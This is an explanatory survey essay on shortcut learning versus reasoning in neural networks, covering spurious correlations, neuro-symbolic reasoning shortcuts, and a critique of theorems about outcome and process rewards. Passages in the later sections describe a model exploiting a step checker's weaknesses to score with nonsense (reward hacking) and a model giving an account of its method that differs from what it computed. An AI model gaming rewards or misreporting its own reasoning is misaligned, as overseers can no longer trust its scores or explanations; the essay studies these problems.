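# Reasoning and shortcut learning in neural networks: how the two are defined and told apart

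## What counts as a shortcut and what counts as reasoning

A neural network is a program with many numerical parameters, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Fitting the examples does not determine how the network gets from a question to an answer. It may work through the structure of the problem, or it may rely on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in the examples, which researchers call shortcut learning. Shortcut learning is hard to tell from reasoning because both give the right answer on familiar questions.

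The usual illustration of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at shows in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out each answer with a hoof. An official commission found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with blinders and with questioners who did not know the answers. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not, and he also failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when it came, and Hans stopped tapping in response to that cue, without doing any arithmetic.

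### Basic terms

The training distribution is the population of examples from which the training data come. For a network that detects pneumonia, it might be chest X-rays from a few hospitals. The standard test uses scans held back at random from training, so the test and training examples come from the same population. This is called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different population, such as scans from a hospital that supplied no training data. Results on the two tests can differ greatly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess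 reasonably well using that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

The link between the token and the disease is a spurious correlation, which is a statistical link between a cue and the answer that holds in some data even though the cue does not determine the answer. A causal feature is the part of a problem's structure that does determine the answer, such as the state of the lungs in a scan or the operations in a sum.

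A structural causal model expresses claims of this kind as equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and random noise. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) uses the example of a warehouse robot whose shelving attempts often fail at red shelves. Floor vibration near a conveyor belt causes the failures, and the red shelves happen to stand there. In the model, closeness to the belt appears in the equation for failure and colour does not. An intervention means changing one variable and observing what happens to the outcome. The failures continue if a red shelf is repainted, but drop if it is moved away from the belt. Pfungst's blinders were an intervention on what the horse could see. With a neural network, experimenters can intervene on the input, on a step the network writes, or on its internal activity.

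Language models can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Asked for 17 × 6, a model might write that 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, then give 102. Developers often train such models further by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, or a process reward, which scores each intermediate step. If the model wrote that 7 × 6 is 40 but still answered 102, it would get full marks under an outcome reward and lose some under a process reward.

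### Rules that pass the usual test and fail a different one

Geirhos and colleagues treat any trained network as a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to outputs, and sort the possible rules by the tests they pass. Their toy problem is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. A rule that answers "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel fails even on the training pictures, because both shapes contain white pixels. Rules that overfit get the training pictures right but fail on new pictures of the same kind. The rules that get the new pictures right too include both shortcuts and what they call the "intended solution". Only an out-of-distribution test separates these two, because shortcuts fail it and the intended solution passes.

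In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. A simple three-layer network learned to use location. It easily classified new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape.

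A shortcut differs from overfitting, and the usual check for overfitting, testing on more held-out data from the same source, will not reveal it. A network that relies on a shortcut can still generalise. Geirhos and colleagues point to image classifiers that label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty. These classifiers generalise far beyond their training images, but in a way nobody intended.

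A shortcut can also use a relevant cue. Standard image classifiers rely heavily on surface texture, so they label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Texture is useful for identifying animals, but the classifiers treat it as the whole definition and ignore shape. This makes the boundary between shortcuts and reasoning less clear than the star-and-moon case suggests, since a network can use relevant information and still ignore too much of it.

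This definition identifies a shortcut by its failures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) instead defines a shortcut by what the model relies on. A task maps some of a dataset's features (the inputs) to others (the targets). An input is relevant if one would use it to solve the task in the intended way. A correlation between a non-relevant input and a target is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

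Steinmann and colleagues use the running example of a classifier that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, so a model can classify many photographs correctly from the background. They call this correlation world-induced because it exists in nature before anyone takes a photograph. If every waterbird picture in the collection also carried one photographer's signature, that correlation would be sampling-induced, because it would come from how people gathered the data. Better data collection would remove the signature correlation, but the background correlation would remain even in a random sample of the world's birds.

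Steinmann and colleagues also argue that the strength of a correlation does not affect whether it is spurious. A cue can always appear with the correct answer and still be something the model should not use. The two definitions differ in such cases. If waterbirds never left the water, a classifier that relied on the background would be using a non-relevant feature, yet it would not fail on any real photograph. Exposing the problem would require an edited image, such as a duck pasted onto a forest background.

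Causal vocabulary helps explain where such correlations come from. A bird's build and abilities influence where it lives and also determine whether it counts as a waterbird. This kind of common cause, called a confounder, makes habitat and label correlate although neither causes the other. (Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" loosely for the shortcut cue itself, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against.) Unreliable correlations can also arise without a confounder. If A causes B and B causes C, then A predicts C quite well until someone sets C by hand.

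Together, these accounts give a workable definition of a shortcut as a way of getting answers that works on the training distribution but fails when a cue it depends on no longer correlates with the answer. This combines the dependence on a cue that Steinmann and colleagues require with the possibility of failure that Geirhos and colleagues require.

A network can avoid shortcuts in this sense without reasoning. A table of all hundred sums of two single digits gives the right answers under any change of wording, font or order, but few people would call looking up an entry reasoning. To count as reasoning, a network usually must also combine the causal features through steps that would give right answers for other values. Authors differ on what else to require. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes complexity, defining reasoning as a "high-complexity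 causal process", while *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) emphasizes validity and uses "solution hacking" for a correct answer reached through an invalid solution process.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A separate line of work starts from systems whose reasoning is correct by construction. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network turns raw input into concepts ("this image shows a 4", "there is a pedestrian"), and a fixed set of rules, supplied in advance, turns the concepts into an answer. The training data normally include labels for the answers but not for the concepts.

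*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a "reasoning shortcut" in neuro-symbolic systems as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that fits the training answers as well as any assignment could, but differs from the true concepts. In symbols, the learned distribution p(C | X) of concepts given inputs reaches the maximum log-likelihood on the training set, but does not equal the true distribution p\*(G | X). The first condition excludes ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a digit and getting the sum wrong, which further training or more examples can correct. Further training does not correct a reasoning shortcut, because the shortcut leaves no error in the training answers.

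A small example shows how a network can get every training sum right while misreading the digits. The network reads two images of handwritten digits, one at a time, and a fixed adder sums the results. The training data contain only 1+4=5 and 2+4=6, in any number of different handwritings. Suppose the network reads every "4" as some digit k. It must then read "1" as 5−k and "2" as 6−k to get the sums right. All three values have to be digits, so k can be anything from 0 to 5. Six ways of reading the digits therefore fit every training example, but only the one with k=4 is correct.

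| "4" read as | "1" read as | "2" read as | Answer to 1+4 | Answer to 2+4 | Answer to 1+2 | Answer to 1+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 (correct) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

With k = 3, the network reads "4" as one too low and "1" and "2" as one too high. Every training sum pairs a 4 with a 1 or a 2, so the errors cancel. On 1+2 the errors add up, and the network outputs 5 instead of 3. More images of 1+4 and 2+4 would not help, because all six readings give the correct totals for them. Adding just one new kind of sum would be enough. If the training data also include 1+1=2, then 2(5−k) must equal 2, so k must be 4, which is the correct reading. Adding 1+2=3 or 4+4=8 would work equally well, because the errors don't cancel in those sums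 either.

The adder is correct in every row of the table. All of the error is in the symbols the network gives it, so "reasoning shortcut" is a slightly misleading name for a fault in what those symbols mean.

Marconato and colleagues give a general way to count these solutions. Let α be a map from true concepts to learned ones, and β the fixed rule that turns concepts into answers. If each input determines its true concepts and the concepts determine the answer, the number of deterministic assignments that fit perfectly is the number of maps α for which β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g of true concepts in the training data. The true assignment always qualifies, and every other assignment that does is a reasoning shortcut. In the digit example, a network that could read each pair of images as a unit would have 42 solutions, because there are six ways to write 5 as a sum of two digits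 and seven ways to write 6. If the network reads one image at a time and processes both in the same way, there are only six solutions. According to Marconato and colleagues, the count depends on the rule, the coverage of the training data, the training objective, and the architecture of the part that extracts concepts.

A network can learn a wrong reading in practice, although the existence of such readings does not prove that it will. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) trained DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this type, on digit pairs from only four sums, with totals of 6, 10, 10 and 12, and it learned an unintended reading.

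One remedy, shown in the worked example, is to add sums until the wrong readings are ruled out. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) tests this by starting with four sums over the digits 0 to 4 and adding others, such as 0+2=2 and 0+3=3, in successive versions of the task. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) notes that digit addition is provably free of reasoning shortcuts when the training data include every combination. When the same reader handles both images, this follows because the data include each digit paired with itself, and a digit whose double is 14, for example, can only be 7.

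Another remedy is to train the same network on a second task. Marconato and colleagues suggest using products as well as sums. In the example, 1×4=4 allows k to be 1 or 4, and 2×4=8 allows 2 or 4. Only k=4 fits both, so the network must read the digits correctly, without training on any new pair of digits.

More data of the same kind does not always help. Suppose a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Because either one requires a stop, a network that labels pedestrians as red lights will still stop whenever it should, even if the training set covers every possible combination of the two. Marconato and colleagues point out that if someone reuses this network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency, it will drive on with people in the road.

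This case fits the definition of Geirhos and colleagues poorly, because while the rule stays the same, no change in the images would expose the confusion, only a change in how the concepts are used. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that accuracy on the answers cannot distinguish the sound network from the faulty one, and that the fault does no harm to someone who wants only accurate answers to that one task. It does matter to anyone who reuses the concepts, or who reads them as an explanation and wrongly concludes that the car stopped for a red light when the street had none.

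It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. A neuro-symbolic system has a written rule and named concepts, so one can say exactly what getting the concepts wrong would mean. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) say that reasoning shortcuts are not well defined for purely neural networks, which encode no explicit knowledge. They still think it worthwhile to use such a network's internal activity to estimate which concepts it has learned. The arithmetic of the example still applies, because any learner that sees only final answers, over a narrow range of problems, may be able to fit them equally well by several internal routes.

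### Three senses of "causal"

Many authors say that real reasoning is "causal" and shortcuts are not. They mean at least three different things by "causal", and a network can meet one of these standards while failing another.

In the first sense, which concerns inputs, a network reasons causally if its answer depends on the features that determine the correct answer. Chen and colleagues' definition uses this sense, as does the contrast between plumage and background. The word "causal" fits arithmetic a little loosely, because 2 and 3 do not cause 5 as a spark causes a fire. But one can still write a structural causal model of how the exam question came to have its answer, with the operands and the operation as causes and the names of the people buying apples left out. The corresponding experiment checks that the network's answer changes when the operands are changed but not when the names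 are.

In the second sense, a chain of thought is causal if its written steps produce the answer, so that a different step would have led to a different result. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an example from Lindsey and colleagues that shows how the two senses differ. When the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, measurements of its internal activity showed that some components behaved like entries in a rough lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60") and others did addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. The answer depended on the two numbers, so it meets the first standard, but the explanation fails the second because the model had used a different method.

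*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* calls the lookup components latent shortcuts, which is a broader use of "shortcut" than the one defined above. Combining a rough table with an exact calculation of the remainder may be a reliable way to add, and unless it fails on some sums, it is just an unfamiliar method. People who are good at mental arithmetic use similar tricks.

A model's chain of thought can also be faithful when the model is using a shortcut. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes arithmetic problems that come with a hint, where 75% of the hints in training are correct. A model that copies the hint will score about 75% without being able to do the sums. If it writes that it is taking the answer from the hint, and then does so, its written reasoning produces the answer and accurately describes the method, but the method is a clear example of a shortcut. Studies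 that measure only faithfulness therefore do not measure whether a model reasons well.

The third sense of reasoning is defined by its subject matter, cause and effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged questions about causes on three rungs. The lowest is association, which covers what we can infer about one variable from another, written P(Y | X). The next is intervention, which covers what would happen to Y if someone set X, written P(Y | do(X)). The top rung is the counterfactual, such as whether a particular box would have fallen if the shelf had stood elsewhere. Data from a lower rung are not in general enough to answer a question on a higher one.

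The shelves show how far association and intervention can differ. Suppose half of the shelves are near the conveyor belt, and the robot fails half the time there and a tenth of the time elsewhere, whatever the shelf's colour. Suppose also that 90% of the shelves near the belt are red, against 10% of the rest. A red shelf is then near the belt with probability 0.9, so the failure rate at red shelves is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. At the other shelves it is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14. Colour looks like a strong risk factor, but if the manager painted every shelf red, the failure rate would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30, and it would be the same if they were all painted blue. Using 0.46 and 0.14 to predict the effect of painting would mistake an association for the effect of an intervention.

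Chang and Geng call this substitution "Rung Collapse", which they define as answering a question on one rung with reasoning from a lower one. They argue that training with an outcome reward reinforces associational reasoning whenever it happens to give the right answer, because the reward depends only on the final answer. Two chains of thought that reach the same answer earn the same reward, even if one rests on association and the other on a correct account of the causes.

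To measure how often this collapse happens, six language models were given 1,360 short scenarios in which the associational answer was wrong by design. The rate of collapse was 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, 3.7% for GPT-5.2 and 0.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. But Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 15.1% in the main run to 3.8% in a re-run with updated prompts, so the wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. The test also scores a wrong answer as a collapse because of how the scenarios are built, though a model can presumably answer wrongly for other reasons.

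In a follow-up experiment, Chang and Geng took scenarios that a model had answered wrongly and tried three kinds of feedback: a critique that named the causal flaw, a critique of the same length and framing without the causal vocabulary, and a bare "Are you sure?" GPT-4 Turbo corrected 58.7%, 52.8% and 5.2% of its errors respectively, and GPT-5.2 corrected 69.9%, 74.5% and 52.6%. Causal content made a modest difference for GPT-4 Turbo and no detectable difference for GPT-5.2, for which any structured criticism worked. "Rung Collapse" therefore describes the form of these errors well enough, but it is weaker as an explanation of their cause. Chang and Geng also note that they examined the reasoning the models wrote out, which need not match the models' internal computation.

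The answer key is also open to doubt. One scenario asks whether printing money to pay war reparations caused the German hyperinflation of the early 1920s. All six models answered yes and gave historically accurate accounts of the mechanism. The key's answer is no, on the grounds that nobody observed what other policies would have led to. By that standard, very few causal claims in history would be justified, so a reader could reasonably agree with the models.

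This third sense is the narrowest, and most of the literature on shortcuts does not depend on it. A proof in algebra, for example, involves no causes and effects in the world. A model could be very bad at questions about interventions, the second rung of Pearl's ladder, and still do algebra using features that are causal in the first sense. Its written steps could also be causal in the second sense, because they produce its answer.

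### Who decides what was intended

Both general definitions depend on what solution people intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule is intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Nothing in their star-and-moon pictures favours shape over location, and they say the network could not have inferred the difference from its training data. Steinmann and colleagues likewise concede that if the task had been to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and plumage the spurious one. The same network, with the same parameters, would take a shortcut under one description of its task and solve the task as intended under the other. On this view, calling a solution a shortcut means only that people wanted a different one, and describes nothing in the network.

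Researchers can leave intentions aside, specify a change of conditions in advance, and measure its effect on performance. The star-and-moon network drops to chance when location no longer goes with shape, whatever its trainers intended. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, where they count a response as shortcut reasoning if the answer is right with a hint in the prompt and wrong once the hint is removed. Pfungst could likewise test the horse with blinders without settling what its owner, von Osten, meant by arithmetic.

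The reply still relies on judgment, because somebody has to choose the change and say which answer is correct after it. Geirhos and colleagues require a good out-of-distribution test to have a well-defined solution. They give the example of a network that learns from natural photographs and is then tested on white noise, where the shift is enormous and there is no right answer. How much judgment is needed depends on the field. Arithmetic needs almost none, because everyone agrees that 1+2 is 3, and the k = 3 network is wrong about it whatever its purpose is taken to be. For a landbird photographed over water, the correct label depends on the intended task. For the causes of the German hyperinflation, the correct answer depends on a standard of proof that historians and statisticians may not share. A charge of shortcut-taking is therefore easiest to support in mathematics and formal logic,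 which may be part of the reason so many of the studies use them.

A verdict of this kind also applies only to the particular change tested. The k = 3 network passes a test with unfamiliar handwriting but fails one with unfamiliar pairs. Passing one test shows that a network does not depend on one cue, but it may still depend on others. Geirhos and colleagues recount that the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of common-sense questions designed to rule out shortcuts, contained more of them than its designers had foreseen. They therefore propose that, in doubtful cases, researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain its results. They adapted this rule from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan laid down for the study of animals. The rule is a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, but it is not evidence that any given network takes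 shortcuts, and Geirhos and colleagues add that networks can acquire high-level abilities.

A network that reads every digit correctly may still fail on a blurred image, and that failure would not show whether it uses a shortcut. A test for shortcuts has to break the link between the cue and the answer while leaving the rest of the problem as hard as it was. Pfungst's blinders alone did not meet this requirement, since a horse might do badly in blinders simply because it dislikes them. His test with a questioner who did not know the answer was better, because Hans could see as well as ever and the sums were no harder. Hans still failed. Critics have pointed out that Pfungst never managed to make Hans stop at a wrong number by acting out the cue there. The equivalent test is easy to run on a neural network, by planting a cue that points to a wrong answer and checking whether the network follows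 it.

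## Theories of why answer-only rewards favour shortcuts

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it cannot separate a shortcut from a sound method when both get every training question right. Something else about training must then determine which one the network learns. Chen and colleagues argue that training settles on shortcuts because they are easier to learn, and that the network's internal representation then keeps the shortcut cue and drops the structure of the problem. They call this "Reward-Induced Manifold Collapse" and support it with three theorems and an experiment on altered arithmetic. The theorems depend heavily on their assumptions.

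### Features, screening and the cost of learning

Chen and colleagues treat each input X as a mixture of three hidden parts, written X = g(C, S, ε). The causal feature C stays the same when a problem is reworded without changing its meaning. The shortcut feature S, such as sentence length or variable names, correlates with the answer only in a particular training distribution. The third part, ε, is irrelevant noise.

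Suppose a worksheet asks for sums of two single digits and prints a hint beside each question, and every hint gives the right total. The digits are C and the hint is S. A pupil who has read the hint learns nothing more about the right total by looking at the digits. Chen and colleagues call this screening and assume that it holds on the training distribution. They write it as R ⊥ C | S, where R is the reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), meaning that C carries no further information about R once S is known. On a distribution where some hints are wrong, the digits again give information about the right total that the hint does not.

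This assumption is very demanding if it has to hold exactly. C determines the right answer, so C can be redundant only if S determines it too, which means the shortcut never fails in training. If only 75% of the hints were right, as in the hint task described earlier, the wrong hints could be identified from the digits and screening would fail. Copying would then earn an average reward of 0.75 and adding would earn 1, so the outcome reward would favour adding. Chen and colleagues also allow an approximate version, in which C adds only a little, but a better method can always earn more reward than a shortcut with exceptions, and more data supplies more exceptions to learn from.

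They measure how hard a feature is to learn by what they call its optimisation complexity. This is the smallest number of training examples that a network of a given type needs to learn the feature to within an error ε, starting from random parameters and using the best possible schedule of learning rates. They avoid Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, because no general method can compute it. They assume that optimisation complexity is far smaller for S than for C, on the grounds that a network can pick up a shortcut from local cues, while reasoning requires it to combine several steps.

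Even if that is true, it does not settle which feature a network will use. If a network needs 500 examples to learn to copy hints and 50,000 to learn to add, then with 1,000 examples it can only have learned to copy, but a million are enough to learn either, so the two numbers no longer predict the outcome. Chen and colleagues therefore also need to assume a simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions when several fit the data, which they take from earlier work rather than derive. Some evidence points to biases of this general kind in reinforcement learning. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove how the agents generalised. But a salient feature need not be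 spurious, so this does not show that agents usually learn shortcuts.

Chen and colleagues express the pull towards simplicity with the information bottleneck, a principle for describing what a good summary of some data should keep. It uses mutual information, I(A;B), the number of bits by which knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. If Z is the network's internal representation, training is supposed to minimise

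−I(Z;R) + β I(X;Z).

The term −I(Z;R) favours representations that predict the reward, and β I(X;Z) penalises those that retain a lot of information about the input. Chen and colleagues say that this objective is a conceptual stand-in, not the loss used in training. They claim that gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, behaves as though β were greater than zero.

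Taken literally, the formula gives a model that is always right the worst possible value of I(Z;R), which is zero, because the model always receives R = 1 and there is no uncertainty about R to reduce. The usual version of the principle uses the correct answer, Y, where Chen and colleagues use R, and their argument makes more sense with Y.

A bigger problem is that the bottleneck gives copying and adding the same score. Two random digits carry about 6.6 bits of information, because there are 100 equally likely pairs, and their total carries about 4.0 bits. The bottleneck therefore favours a representation that holds only the total over one that holds both digits, since both predict the answer equally well. But I(X;Z) measures only how much information the representation retains about the input. That amount is the same whether the network copied the total from the hint or added the digits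 and then discarded them, so any preference for copying has to come from the assumption about how hard each is to learn.

### Theorem 1: what screening implies

According to the first theorem, if screening holds and the shortcut S is much easier to learn than C, then training with an outcome reward "admits" a representation Z ≈ h(S), which depends only on S. For this representation, I(Z;C | S) = 0, meaning that Z carries no information about C beyond what S already provides. If screening holds only approximately, I(Z;C | S) is small instead of zero.

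Chen and colleagues first note that because S is enough to predict the training reward, some function h(S) must do nearly as well as any alternative. They then compare h(S) with representations that also encode C, and conclude that training favours h(S) because it earns a similar reward and is easier to learn. The equation I(Z;C | S) = 0 follows immediately, because anyone who knows S can already compute h(S) and learns nothing new about C from its value.

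The equation therefore adds nothing to the statement that Z = h(S), and it does not identify a shortcut. It also holds for the network that adds the two digits and keeps only the total. On the training worksheet the hint always equals the total, so the hint determines this network's Z, and I(Z;C | S) is zero. The two networks behave differently only when a hint is wrong, which never happens in the training distribution that the equation describes.

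The proof establishes that a good shortcut exists, which is a real, if modest, result. Chen and colleagues go further when they introduce the theorem as showing "the inevitability of Manifold Collapse". That would require showing that training selects the shortcut, but the proof includes no learning rule, no network and no account of how parameters change between updates. Their assumptions might well hold in many cases, but the proof gives no evidence that networks prefer shortcuts.

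Optimisation complexity counts the examples needed to learn something from random parameters, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a model already trained on a great deal of text. A model that can already add reliably needs no further examples to learn addition, but it might need quite a few to learn that the worksheet's hints are trustworthy. For such a model, reasoning might need only slightly more examples than the shortcut, or even fewer.

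### Theorem 2: coverage and the amount of data

Developers often respond to brittle reasoning by training on more data. Chen and colleagues' second theorem is meant to show why this can fail. They group together all problems that require the same logic and define the semantic coverage of a training set, η, as roughly the share of these groups in which the training shortcut still gives right answers. If δ is the least average loss that a shortcut-using model suffers on the rest, its loss on a broad out-of-distribution test is at least

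(1 − η) δ.

For example, suppose the hints are right for 80% of the kinds of problem in a test, and a model that copies them gets 90% of the others wrong. Its error rate is then at least 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. This bound does not depend on the size of the training set, N, so the model will make these errors whether it trained on a thousand worksheets or a billion.

Theorem 1 is correct, but its proof assumes that the model's prediction is f(S), a function of the shortcut alone. The theorem therefore shows that a model which uses only the shortcut fails where the shortcut fails. It cannot show whether more data would lead a network to stop relying on the shortcut, because it assumes that the model uses only the shortcut at every dataset size N. Chen and colleagues cite the bound as a reason why larger datasets do not repair reasoning, but their argument relies on this same assumption.

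They advise widening coverage with more diverse data, including counterfactual examples in which the shortcut and the correct logic disagree. This is sensible, but if η is the share of problems where the shortcut holds, it would not raise η. Correcting the misprinted hints in the test would raise η, because the shortcut would then hold more often. Adding worksheets with wrong hints to the training set leaves copying correct on the same share of test problems. The new worksheets instead break the screening assumption, because the digits now carry information that the hint lacks. Copying no longer gets full reward, so training favours adding. If the network starts to add, the bound no longer applies to it.

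The formal definition of η is slightly different. It counts a group of problems as covered if at least one training example has a shortcut feature that is "not spurious" for that group, so extra data can raise η but never lower it. The difficulty is that each group contains all problems with the same logic. 3 + 4 with a correct hint is in the same group as 3 + 4 with a wrong one, so there is no single answer to whether the hint holds for that group.

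### Theorem 3: step rewards as a filter

Chen and colleagues use their third theorem to argue for process rewards. The usual explanation for why these rewards work is that they give more frequent feedback, but Chen and colleagues think the rewards also change which solutions are acceptable. They describe reasoning as a chain of steps, Z₁ to Z_T, in which each step follows from the one before, and a shortcut as a jump from the question straight to the answer. They argue that if the shortcut cannot produce valid steps throughout the chain, no parameter setting that relies on it can be optimal under a process reward. They call this a topological filter.

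If every shortcut fails at some step, and at least one other method passes at every step, then the top-scoring methods obviously include no shortcuts. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether shortcuts really do fail. Chen and colleagues think they do because a crude heuristic ("answer is 5") contains too little information to generate a coherent derivation.

This is partly right, because a model that writes valid steps for thousands of new problems must be able to carry out those steps somehow, and a model trained only on answers need not have that ability. But the network also has the full question and many memorised derivations, so it does not have to build the steps out of the shortcut. The valid steps it writes also need not be the ones that produce its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method, which was not the method it had used, and a process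 reward based only on the written steps would have given that description full marks. On the worksheet, a model could write out a correct addition and then take its final answer from the hint, and no step reward would detect this as long as every hint is right.

The formal constraint in the theorem has the same flaw as the bottleneck formula. It requires the steps to have positive mutual information with their rewards, I(Z_t;R_t) > ε. A perfect reasoner passes every check, so its step rewards never vary and the mutual information is zero. Elsewhere in the proof, Chen and colleagues use a different objective, the log-probability that each step is valid, which avoids this problem.

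The checker is usually another trained model with its own weaknesses. Chen and colleagues reply that the filter still works as long as the checker's shortcuts are not "perfectly aligned" with those of the model it checks. They then take this to mean that the two sets of failures are disjoint or orthogonal, which is a much stricter condition. If the sets partly overlap, a model trained by reinforcement learning can exploit the shared failures to earn a high score without sound reasoning. For example, if the checker passes anything laid out like algebra, the model will learn to write nonsense in that layout. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the drawbacks of process rewards, which it describes as harder to collect than outcome rewards and easier to hack if badly specified.

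Step rewards can also distort behaviour even when every score is accurate. Suppose a model gets one point for each valid step and one for the right answer. A four-step solution earns 5 points, while ten lines of true but pointless algebra with no answer earn 10. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares the two kinds of reward in small language models, warns that step feedback can produce needlessly long chains of reasoning unless something constrains the whole solution. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the general condition for avoiding such distortion. Every behaviour with the highest total step reward must also have the best final outcome. Adding up separate scores for each step can violate this condition.

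A known remedy is potential-based shaping, which rewards each step only for the change in a chosen measure of progress. Leaving aside any discount for later steps, the rewards add up to final progress minus initial progress whatever route the model takes, so padding adds nothing. *Agentic In-Context Learning* notes that this preserves the set of actions that are best under the outcome reward. That is a disadvantage for Chen and colleagues' purposes, because a shortcut that gets every training answer right is already among the best behaviours under the outcome reward and remains so after shaping. Shaping may still change what the network learns first. To filter out shortcuts, a step reward must mark down some behaviours that reach the right answer, without ever ranking a wrong answer highest. This requires a checker that can identify sound steps.

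Another result bears on the explanation that Chen and colleagues want to go beyond, which is that process rewards work because their feedback is denser. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that a dataset with only total rewards can be converted into one with a reward for each step with little statistical loss. The loss grows at most polynomially with the number of steps and depends on how well the data cover the states and actions that a policy might reach. So with good coverage, learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from steps. This is consistent with Theorem 3, because the result is about how much data is needed to earn a high reward, and a perfect shortcut earns a high reward too. If process rewards have a special advantage in principle, it therefore probably comes from the solutions they rule out.

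### The experiment with altered arithmetic

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues took 500 problems from the test set of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. They had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each one under an explicit false rule, such as that addition comes before multiplication. After discarding the unsolvable ones, they had 472 problems, each in an ordinary and an altered version. They compared three models under outcome and process rewards, averaging over five runs.

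| Model | Reward | Ordinary problems (%) | Altered problems (%) | Drop (points) | Share of ordinary accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.01 | 38.14 | 29.87 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.92 | 58.69 | 11.23 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.24 | 43.64 | 35.60 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.06 | 73.35 | 7.71 | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.44 | 22.03 | 24.41 | 47% |
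| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.80 | 36.78 | 11.02 | 77% |

The choice of reward made little difference on ordinary problems but a large difference on altered ones. Qwen2.5-7B solved about 140 more of the 472 altered problems with process rewards than with outcome rewards. The pattern holds for all three models, and the variation between runs is far too small to explain it. Chen and colleagues also read some of the models' written work and found that models trained with outcome rewards often restated the new rule correctly but then calculated with the old one.

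It is less clear that these models were taking a shortcut. Chen and colleagues count the ordinary order of operations as S, the spurious feature, and the altered rule in the prompt as C. But in ordinary problems the usual rule determines the answer, which is what defines a causal feature. It is also no simpler to apply, since 2 + 3 × 4 takes two operations whether multiplication comes first (2 + 12 = 14) or addition does (5 × 4 = 20). A model that answers 14 has used the method that was right in all its earlier experience and has failed to follow an unusual instruction. That is a real weakness, which could be called habit or poor instruction-following, but if it counts as a shortcut, so does almost any knowledge that someone could ask a model to set aside.

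The experiment also misapplies the definition of optimisation complexity. Chen and colleagues set the complexity of the ordinary rule at about zero because the models already know it from earlier training. But their definition counts from random parameters, and a model starting there needs a great many examples to learn the order of operations. If prior knowledge does count, then a simple rule is just a familiar one, and the experiment shows that models fall back on familiar methods. This is plausible, but it has little to do with whether reasoning is complex.

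They also suggest that larger models may be getting better at memorising shortcuts, because the drop under outcome rewards was 29.87 points in the smaller Qwen model and 35.60 in the larger one. The last column of the table does not support this. Both models kept about 55% of their ordinary accuracy, and the larger one did better on the altered problems as well. It lost more points because its ordinary accuracy was higher to begin with.

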